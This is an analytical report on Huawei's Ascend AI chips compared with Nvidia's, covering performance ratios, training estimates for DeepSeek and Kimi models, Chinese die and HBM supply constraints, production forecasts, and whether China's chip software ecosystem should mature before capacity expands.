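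Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that four Ascend 950s were equivalent to about one Nvidia GB300. Ryan Cunningham tested that ratio for different kinds of work, mostly against the Ascend 950DT, the version Huawei designed for training.

| What is compared | Ascends per GB300 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | About 2 | Chip specifications |
| Peak arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 | Chip specifications |
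| Inference throughput, 950DT | 2.9 to 3.3 | Model |
| Inference overall | 3 to 5 | Model, checked against a measured Nvidia system |
| Large-scale training, 910C or 950DT | 8 to 10 | Model |

Huawei does better in inference because it depends mostly on memory, where the gap between the two chips is smallest.

Ryan Cunningham estimates that it takes three to five Ascends to match one Nvidia GB300 on inference. In a public benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. Dividing these figures gives about four to six Ascends per GB300. His range is lower, presumably because the benchmark used shorter prompts, faster settings and software tuned for Nvidia.

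He also estimates that the same 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. He puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so its Huawei chips could plausibly meet average demand. If demand at the busiest hours is twice the average, however, the upper end of that range would exceed the chips' capacity, which is consistent with DeepSeek charging double in the daytime. Electricity is less of a handicap, since he estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, though the older 910C uses about three times as much.

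The training ratio is the least certain. The GB300's peak is only about five times the 950DT's, so a ratio of eight to ten requires the GB300 to turn a much larger share of its peak into useful work. If the 950DT manages 30% MFU and runs 75% of the time, it delivers 22.5% of its peak, and the GB300 would have to deliver 36 to 45%. A very good Nvidia run can do that, but Beam's pretraining delivered only 14%, which would make the ratio about three. With the worst Ascend assumptions in his range (18.9% MFU and 40% running time) and the best Nvidia ones, the ratio would be about thirty.

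Eight to ten Ascend 950s per GB300 is therefore a reasonable estimate for two well-run clusters, but nobody has published a test in which one team trained the same model on both chips. Liang's figure of 200,000 Ascend 950s for a DeepSeek run at the largest American scale assumes four per GB300. At eight to ten, the run would take 400,000 to 500,000.

Ryan Cunningham applied the same model to Kimi K3, a strong model with 104 billion active parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. He estimates that pretraining it took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do in 49 days (with a range of 33 to 146) and 50,000 GB300s in about five days. These figures are modelled because Huawei had not yet begun to supply the 950DT in volume.

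### The Ascend 950DT and the 256,000-card cluster

Since September 2026, Huawei and its customers have announced much more about training on the newest Ascend chips than they have supported with public measurements. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 September, Huawei said it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told journalists that the cluster was for training and that six or seven Chinese laboratories would aim for models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said that tests of training on the 950DT had gone "pretty good" (Huawei, 2026), but he gave no MFU, failure rate or cluster size.

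At the efficiency Ryan Cunningham assumes, 256,000 Huawei 950DT cards could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in about ten days. Huawei measured 30% MFU on 6,000 chips and would have to maintain it in a cluster more than 40 times as large. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of this size would lose a card about every ten minutes.

*Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (Global Times, 2026) reports Huawei's statement that the 950 supernode was already in large-scale commercial use and that customers had installed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes of all kinds. But in his answers, Xu said the 950PR, the inference version, was on the market in limited numbers, and that supernodes built on the 950DT were still in testing, with large-scale supply due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Few outside teams can therefore have trained a large model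 on the 950DT by early December.

Huawei also moved its next training chip, the 960DT, up three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, so it could be ready within months of the 950DT's arrival in large numbers. Faster chips help customers, but engineers may have to retune their kernels before they have finished learning the 950DT.

The best independent tests so far are of the 950PR. Shan and Patel ran small timing programs on one and found that Huawei sells or tests many variants of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the dies and memory stacks it receives meet the full specification. These differences complicate tuning. On their chip, which has 56 cores for general arithmetic, the delay in reading memory rose from 182 to 391 nanoseconds when they split the work into 64 pieces instead of 56, probably because eight pieces had to wait for a second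 round. A kernel tuned for 56 cores could slow down for the same reason on a variant with fewer.

Shan and Patel nevertheless call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their evidence is strongest for DeepSeek, whose engineers wrote many of the kernels its models need. That evidence doesn't show that a company with a different model and fewer kernel specialists would find the chips easy to use.

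DeepSeek's next model should provide a better test. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950. If V5 is the model with about 150 billion active parameters that Liang described to investors, and DeepSeek trains it on 35 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If we scale up the estimate for Kimi K3, 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs would need a little over two months. The 16,000 Ascend 950s that DeepSeek had obtained by the investor meeting would need almost seven months, even if they trained as well as the 950DT, and couldn't serve users during that time. DeepSeek could shorten this by training in FP8, but it would still need many more chips.

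Xu expected many Chinese companies to train on the 950DT from 2027. He told the journalists that this would depend more on how many chips Huawei could supply than on how hard it pushed the companies.

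## How many AI chips China can make

Like any accelerator, an Ascend needs processor dies, HBM and packaging. Through 2025, Huawei got many of its dies from TSMC and most of its HBM from Samsung in South Korea. Its stocks of both are running out, so its output increasingly depends on what Chinese suppliers can make.

### Dies and yield

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and splits each fine pattern over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can add defects. SMIC's densest process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at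 least 2030.

Defects do the most damage to large dies. If they land on the wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example based on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies worked, *D* would be about 0.0026. The table applies the same density to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer and ignores the incomplete dies at its edge.

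| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | About 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | About 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The Ascend 910C and 950 each contain two dies, so one wafer would give about nine 910Cs or 31 950s. A 950 has only about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, while a 910C has almost 80%. But a wafer of 950s delivers about twice as much total computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, which is probably why Huawei shrank the dies.

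SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, and Huawei can sell a partly faulty die as a version with fewer cores, so real output per wafer may be higher. But smaller dies yield better at any defect density, and their advantage grows as that density rises.

Huawei relied on dies from both SMIC and TSMC in 2024 and 2025. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through another company, in breach of American rules. That was enough for 800,000 of the older 910B, which uses one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which uses two. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026.

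Estimates of China's capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's output at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives fewer than 20,000 for the whole country in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* says that forecasters don't always agree on which processes count as advanced, and don't always separate mass production from pilot runs. It also cites a Financial Times report that three fabs being built for Huawei would together exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines.

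Even the low figure would cover Huawei's needs in 2026. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s that year. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would need 2.7 million good dies, or about 3,600 wafers a month at the yields in the table. Doubling the defect density would raise that to about 10,000. SMIC also makes phone processors and other designers' chips, which would tighten supply, but a shortage of dies probably won't limit Huawei that year.

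### The memory stockpile and CXMT

Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the time an American ban took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, and seven million of those in the single month between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI's assumptions show how much remained for 2026:

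1. If 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, at 16 gigabytes each, it received about 166 million gigabytes.
2. By the end of 2025 it had built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. With a fifth of the memory lost in packaging, they used about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Smuggling adds an uncertain amount. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) allege in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that suppliers used weak solder to attach Samsung memory to a cheap processor die, exported the result as a finished chip, and left Chinese buyers to remove the memory. Patel and colleagues later thought this route had closed, though others might exist. Epoch AI estimates smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls its figure highly speculative.

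The main Chinese source of HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM. It planned to start mass-producing HBM3, which its rivals have already moved past, in the first half of 2026. In April, ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering only sample quantities of materials. In October, CXMT was preparing limited production of the newer HBM3E, although only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, the chips performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

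At a yield of 25%, a wafer gives about a third as much usable memory as it would at 70%. Yields usually improve as manufacturers gain practice from producing in volume. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

The shortage of ordinary memory gives CXMT, like its foreign rivals, less incentive to switch wafers to HBM. CXMT earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. Its stock-market prospectus doesn't list an HBM project. However, Chinese chip designers pay several times the normal price for smuggled HBM, so they would probably pay CXMT well too.

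Huawei has avoided part of the problem with the Ascend 950PR, its chip for reading prompts, which can work with half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that Huawei used something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. Tom's Hardware describes the memory as HBM. Epoch AI's inference seems more likely, because 750,000 of these chips with 128 gigabytes each would need 96 million gigabytes, more than twice what remained of the HBM stockpile.

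### Packaging

China is relatively strong in packaging, as companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But it still lacks large-scale experience with HBM. CXMT is spending at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) on a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, and aims to finish the plant by the end of 2026.

Huawei's plans will make packaging harder. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3, so Huawei has to get most of its promised speed increases by putting more or larger dies into each package. The chance that a package fails rises with the number of parts, as it does in an HBM stack. A 910C has ten parts, two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If each part had a 98% chance of success, about 82% of these packages would work, compared with about 67% of packages with twenty parts.

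### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI based its forecast of Huawei's chip production on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it considers the binding constraint. It calculated how many chips Chinese HBM could support from the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers that CXMT would devote to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of this output in 2026 but only 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers took more. It then added 10% for output from a smaller company, XMC.

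A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so capacity that opens late in the year adds nothing to that year's output. Epoch AI accounted for this delay and treated the wafer figures as year-end rates, which together cut its 2026 estimate by three-quarters. It then divided the usable memory by the amount each chip needs. It estimated Nvidia's production similarly, using a 52% share of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% afterwards.

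The forecast for 2026 also includes chips that don't use Chinese HBM. The last column converts chips to H100-equivalents, counting a 950 as 0.51 based on its 8-bit speed. A 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format, so it counts as about 0.79 based on its 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
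| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

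The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. CXMT would have had to start the wafers for those chips by about July, but in October it was still preparing limited production of HBM3E. Without those chips, Huawei's share would be about 3.3%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

Epoch AI expects that Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it could use only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Epoch therefore finds that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. But the calculation leaves out the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's units in 2026, because that chip doesn't use HBM. Counting all the chips that could run on Chinese memory of any kind gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's output.

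Memory bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic for a company that mainly wants to generate text. Huawei's output is also larger relative to Nvidia's by this measure, at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, again counting only chips with Chinese HBM.

### Why the bottleneck moves from memory to chips

Epoch AI splits the gap in compute into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the arithmetic it attaches to each gigabyte:

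- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which makes a gap of almost 200-fold.
- In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100-fold.

The memory gap shrinks as CXMT devotes more wafers to HBM and improves its yield. Meanwhile, Nvidia is moving to faster chips that provide more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could also increase computing power per gigabyte, but that takes more silicon, and SMIC's wafer supply could then become the limit.

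More memory alone wouldn't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, China makes two million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

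In the long term, Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking processor dies, a technique called LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030, because larger dies have lower yields. Both dies in a stack have to work, so at the defect density used earlier, about half of all stacks of Kirin-sized dies would work (0.7²), but fewer than 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

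### Conflicting counts of Huawei's chips

Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output differ by more than sevenfold in units. The gap narrows when they are converted to H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's factors, which count a 910B as 0.32 of an H100.

| Source | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American official | 2025 | 200,000 | At most 160,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | 560,000 |
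| Patel and colleagues, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| Reported Huawei target | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs | 470,000 |
| Reported Huawei target | 2026 | 750,000 950PRs | 380,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The official's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 is almost certainly too low for total output. Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Sales of 200,000 chips would mean an average of $37,500 each, close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far faster B300. Sales of 805,000 would mean a more believable $9,300. The official may have counted only what Chinese factories could make without stockpiled foreign supplies. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 under that condition is not much higher.

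Huawei's supernode deployments also point to a higher number. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3s, according to its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), and each can hold up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. If most were full, they alone would account for almost 400,000 chips by September 2026, but Huawei didn't break them down by size.

The two targets for 2026 cover different chips and together come to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total. The target of 600,000 Huawei 910Cs comes from a news report that IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, reposted. It includes dies that Huawei already had in stock and relies on the company's own yield estimates. Epoch AI found enough high-bandwidth memory for only 430,000 of the 910Cs, so Huawei would need more smuggled memory to meet that target.

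Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, 60% more than in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of compute for 2026 is higher than Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2025 by a similar percentage. Prices also rose, so the similar growth is only rough support for Epoch AI's forecast.

### Trading chip quality for number, links and power

Huawei's supernodes make up for slower chips by using more of them. The Shenzhen team post-trained V4-Pro on the CloudMatrix 384, a supernode of 910C chips. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Patel, Nishball and Xie compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips.

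| | CloudMatrix 384 compared with one GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | About 1.7 times (300,000 trillion FLOP per second) |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Electricity | 4.1 times |

Huawei's CloudMatrix is faster than Nvidia's rack but uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per operation. That is less of a problem in China, which since about 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole American grid. The links between chips are also expensive. Nvidia uses copper cables within its rack, but these can't reach across the CloudMatrix's 16 racks, so Huawei's system needs 6,912 optical transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, described the strategy as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power, according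 to Geopolitechs.

HBM can't be part of that trade when it is the scarce input. One CloudMatrix uses enough HBM for about 260 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which together would do more than twice as much arithmetic. Linking chips doesn't add HBM, so if Huawei has enough for 300,000 Ascends, it can build only 300,000, whether it sells them in servers of eight or supernodes of 384.

A supernode can still get more useful work out of each chip by raising MFU. Huawei says its simulations of a 100,000-chip cluster show a 2.75-fold gain in MFU from supernodes of about 4,000 chips. A gain that large would allow much more computing with the same scarce memory, but Huawei hasn't published a measurement to support it.

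Larger supernodes also lose some of the advantage of close links. In the CloudMatrix, all 384 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't maintain that across the 8,192 chips of its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so distant chips share links that may be congested, and software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between distant parts of the machine. The SuperPoD it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerator cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

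### The roadmap and suppliers after September 2026

Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin, to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, the Ascend 950. Rubin does 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and the Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion. Huawei has since moved the Ascend 960DT up to early 2027. It should do 4,000 trillion, and the 960PR, due in the third quarter, should do 8,000 trillion. If both arrive on time, the gap will narrow to about ninefold and then about fourfold. In 8-bit arithmetic, however, both 960 chips should do only 2,000 trillion.

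The faster 960DT won't raise the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes while HBM is scarce. It has twice the 8-bit speed of the 950DT but also twice the memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 144, so a fixed supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many chips.

The 960PR may help more. Its memory has the same ratio of bandwidth to capacity as the 950PR's, about a third of the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will again use something cheaper than HBM. Before the new roadmap came out, Epoch AI had seen no sign that Huawei planned to do this. If Huawei does, it could keep making more chips for reading prompts even while HBM supply limits its output of chips for training and writing answers.

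CXMT now has the money to grow. It raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July, and its share of global DRAM revenue reached 9% in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimates it could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. The 100,000 HBM wafers in Epoch AI's forecast would be a fifth of that, so CXMT is unlikely to be limited by cleanroom space and more likely to be limited by its yields and access to equipment.

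Huawei will have to share this memory with other Chinese chip designers. In August, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing designer Cambricon were testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). Moore Threads plans a 100,000-GPU cluster with JD Cloud, Global Times reports. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory became more expensive.

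SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, he said, AI memory supply may roughly match demand while computing chips stay scarce (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's bottleneck to move away from memory at about the same time. However, Zhao was describing the market as a whole, and his company gains if customers expect its wafers to stay scarce.

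## Should the ecosystem mature before capacity expands?

Memory will probably limit China's output of AI chips until about 2028, so Chinese companies have good reason to get as much as possible out of the chips they already have. Some people conclude that the ecosystem should mature before capacity expands. They may be making any of three claims:

- Buyers should wait for good software before they order large fleets.
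- Engineers should prove a chip and its network on a small cluster before they build a large one.
- Manufacturers should secure memory and packaging before they add production lines for processor dies.

Different people make these decisions, and evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, a slow kernel doesn't justify postponing a memory plant.

An industry can also develop software and build factories at the same time, because they need different resources. Software takes engineers and test chips, while factories take machines, cleanrooms and years of construction. The two compete mainly when a company must decide when to spend a fixed budget, or when developers test on chips that could otherwise serve customers.

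Setting chips aside for developers takes only a small share of supply. Huawei should make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and it allotted 16,000 Ascend 950s, or 1% of that total, to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's work on those chips makes all the others just over 1% more productive, China gains compute overall. The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro almost tripled its model FLOP utilisation (MFU), so a 1% gain is easy to reach, provided that other users adopt the fixes.

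### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

At an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued for putting the ecosystem first. The record of the meeting, which DeepSeek hasn't confirmed, leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). In the Chinese text on the financial site Gelonghui, an investor asks whether Chinese hardware can catch up before developers reach artificial general intelligence. Liang replies that it may take a few years, and that China has to solve the ecosystem problem before the production capacity problem because the ecosystem is "a question of confidence" (信心的问题).

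Liang bought the 16,000 Ascends more to help Huawei get its ecosystem right than for their computing power. He reckoned they were equivalent to only 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, and said the large internet companies were getting about ten times as many. He also said the Ascends could train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next one. That is plausible, because if they reached 30% MFU and made progress 75% of the time, they could pretrain a model of V4-Pro's size in about two months, but the larger model Liang hopes to build would take almost seven.

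He expected the ecosystem to be ready within a year, after which the only problem would be "not enough production capacity" (产能不够). He was optimistic because AI can now write much of the missing software, the TileLang language makes kernels quick to write, and chips designed only for AI don't need the compatibility with gaming cards that shaped CUDA. He thought capacity would probably remain the limit from 2026 to 2028, but not in five years.

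Liang's year ends in May 2027. By early December 2026 DeepSeek had published its Ascend kernels and inference code, so inference was on schedule. Training was harder to judge because Huawei had not yet begun to ship its training chip, the 950DT, in volume.

Liang says that capacity is already the limit, and he doesn't suggest that Huawei should make fewer chips until the software is ready. Nvidia's software already works, and he told investors that he would happily spend all of DeepSeek's new funding on Nvidia chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price.

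DeepSeek can also be patient with Huawei. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Liang's remark that the internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can get some Nvidia chips that don't comply with export rules. A company without that alternative has to run its services on whatever Huawei can deliver, even if the software is still immature.

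According to a news story reposted by CryptoRank, ByteDance and Alibaba began planning orders for Huawei's Ascend 950PR after receiving samples in January 2026, and demand rose sharply after DeepSeek released V4 with support for Huawei's chips. A few samples and one well-known model seem to have given buyers enough confidence not to wait for the whole ecosystem to mature.

### The view that supply already binds

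Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that training on Ascend would depend mainly on "how much supply capacity we will have". In the answers Huawei published, he also said he hoped suppliers would expand faster. He added that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad because it couldn't meet demand even within China.

Xu has an interest in blaming a chip shortage rather than Huawei's software, but other evidence supports him. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, estimates that Chinese designers will supply the country with up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about a million made overseas. Demand is far above five million. Some buyers may have placed the same order with several suppliers, but demand would exceed supply even if a quarter of the five million were duplicates.

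Software still matters in a shortage, most of all to a company that can't buy more chips. But the shortage weakens the argument for postponing purchases. If one company waits, another takes its chips, and the company that waited goes to the back of the queue.

### Software improves through use

Xu has also argued that Huawei's software can't mature until people use it. In a September 2025 interview reported by Sun, he compared choosing a chip with dating: "You have to try it, use it." Engineers solve problems as they run into them, he said, and if one company can make the chip work, so can another.

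Huawei's history supports him. After American sanctions in 2019, the company had so few Ascend 910s that it "didn't dare sell them to internet customers", Xu recalled. It sold them only to important state industries and public services. Internet companies were the customers most likely to run large and varied models, and so to find bugs and missing kernels, so the chip shortage probably slowed software development too.

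Huawei's software therefore needs buyers in order to improve, but buyers want good software. Nvidia escaped this circle with its gaming cards. Huawei has no such cards, so it needs a few capable buyers to accept poor software for a while. DeepSeek filled that role with its 16,000 chips, and because it publishes its kernels, other buyers can use them without repeating the work.

### Idle data centres, 2024 and 2025

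In China, investors installed computing capacity before users were ready for it. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. A Reuters investigation published in Malay Mail (2025) found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

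Many of these centres were then underused. Four people told Reuters in July 2025 that the centres were running at about 20 to 30% of capacity. Caiwei Chen, who investigated the boom for MIT Technology Review, found many new facilities "sitting empty", according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites an estimate from Chinese media that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Builders cancelled over 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

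These estimates are rough. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the belief that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption, and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ 15-fold. They have mapped more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data, so it benefits if other counts look wrong, but such a wide range of estimates is a good reason for caution.

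Poor software explains some of the idleness. In *Tech war*, Pan (2024) reported for the South China Morning Post that officials had quietly told many government-backed projects to prefer Chinese chips. Experts told Pan that hardware from different Chinese brands was hard to configure, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that Chinese GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or use a foreign model needed Nvidia cards.

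But the people he and Reuters interviewed blamed location and weak demand at least as much. Helen Fang of HSBC said the idle centres tended to be far from big cities or too small for mainstream customers. Many western sites still hadn't met the government's target of sending data to users within 20 milliseconds. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, warned in April 2024 that local governments were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans, although China still had few popular applications to use the computing power.

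The government has also treated idle centres mainly as a problem of too few customers. According to Reuters' source, China's state planning agency began to require new centres to have a buyer under contract for their computing power and to meet a minimum rate of use. Such a rule would have stopped many of the failed projects whatever chips they used, and it would still allow a centre with immature software to open if a customer had agreed to use it.

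The boom also shows that buying many chips doesn't improve their software unless people run demanding jobs on them. A 2025 ChinaTalk article describes how companies and local governments with little technical knowledge rushed to buy GPUs, which ended up scattered across low-quality data centres. If 100,000 chips are split among 100 centres of 1,000 each, nobody can run a large training job on them or find the faults that only large jobs cause.

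### Surplus and shortage at the same time

By 2026 China had too few advanced chips and too many older ones. Amanda Liang (2026) blames the idle lower-end capacity on software incompatibility, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, told an industry conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

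Rents show how much less customers will pay for an older Huawei chip. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 Western Average Price Rises, A100 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Adjusted Upward* gives prices for September 2026. In western China, an eight-card server of Nvidia H100s rented for 81,000 yuan a month, while one with Huawei's Ascend 910B rented for 13,750 yuan. The 910B has about 0.32 of the H100's speed, so

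13,750 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 43,000 yuan per H100-equivalent server

For the same theoretical speed, renting Huawei's 910B costs about 53% as much as renting an H100. The discount also reflects the 910B's smaller memory, so software can explain only part of it. Prices also vary by location, and the same Huawei server costs 42% more around Beijing than in western China.

Unused capacity can become useful later. Sixth Tone compares the idle centres with the "dark fibre" that American companies laid in the late 1990s. By some estimates, 85 to 95% of that fibre went unused for years, but it later provided cheap capacity for companies such as Google and Netflix. The comparison works for the data centres' buildings and power connections but much less well for their chips. Liang expects an Ascend chip to last three years at most, so an owner who leaves one idle until demand arrives can't expect to recover its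 cost.

### Ren Zhengfei's forecast of a surplus

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted on 14 November 2025 that compute would soon be in surplus. Huawei released the transcript on 5 December, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Ren was answering a Princeton doctoral student who had asked how Huawei would cope with long-term limits on resources. In Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), he asks how many of the planned Ascend 970 chips anyone would need and where they would be used. He said nobody could predict demand accurately or even be sure that it would grow in a straight line.

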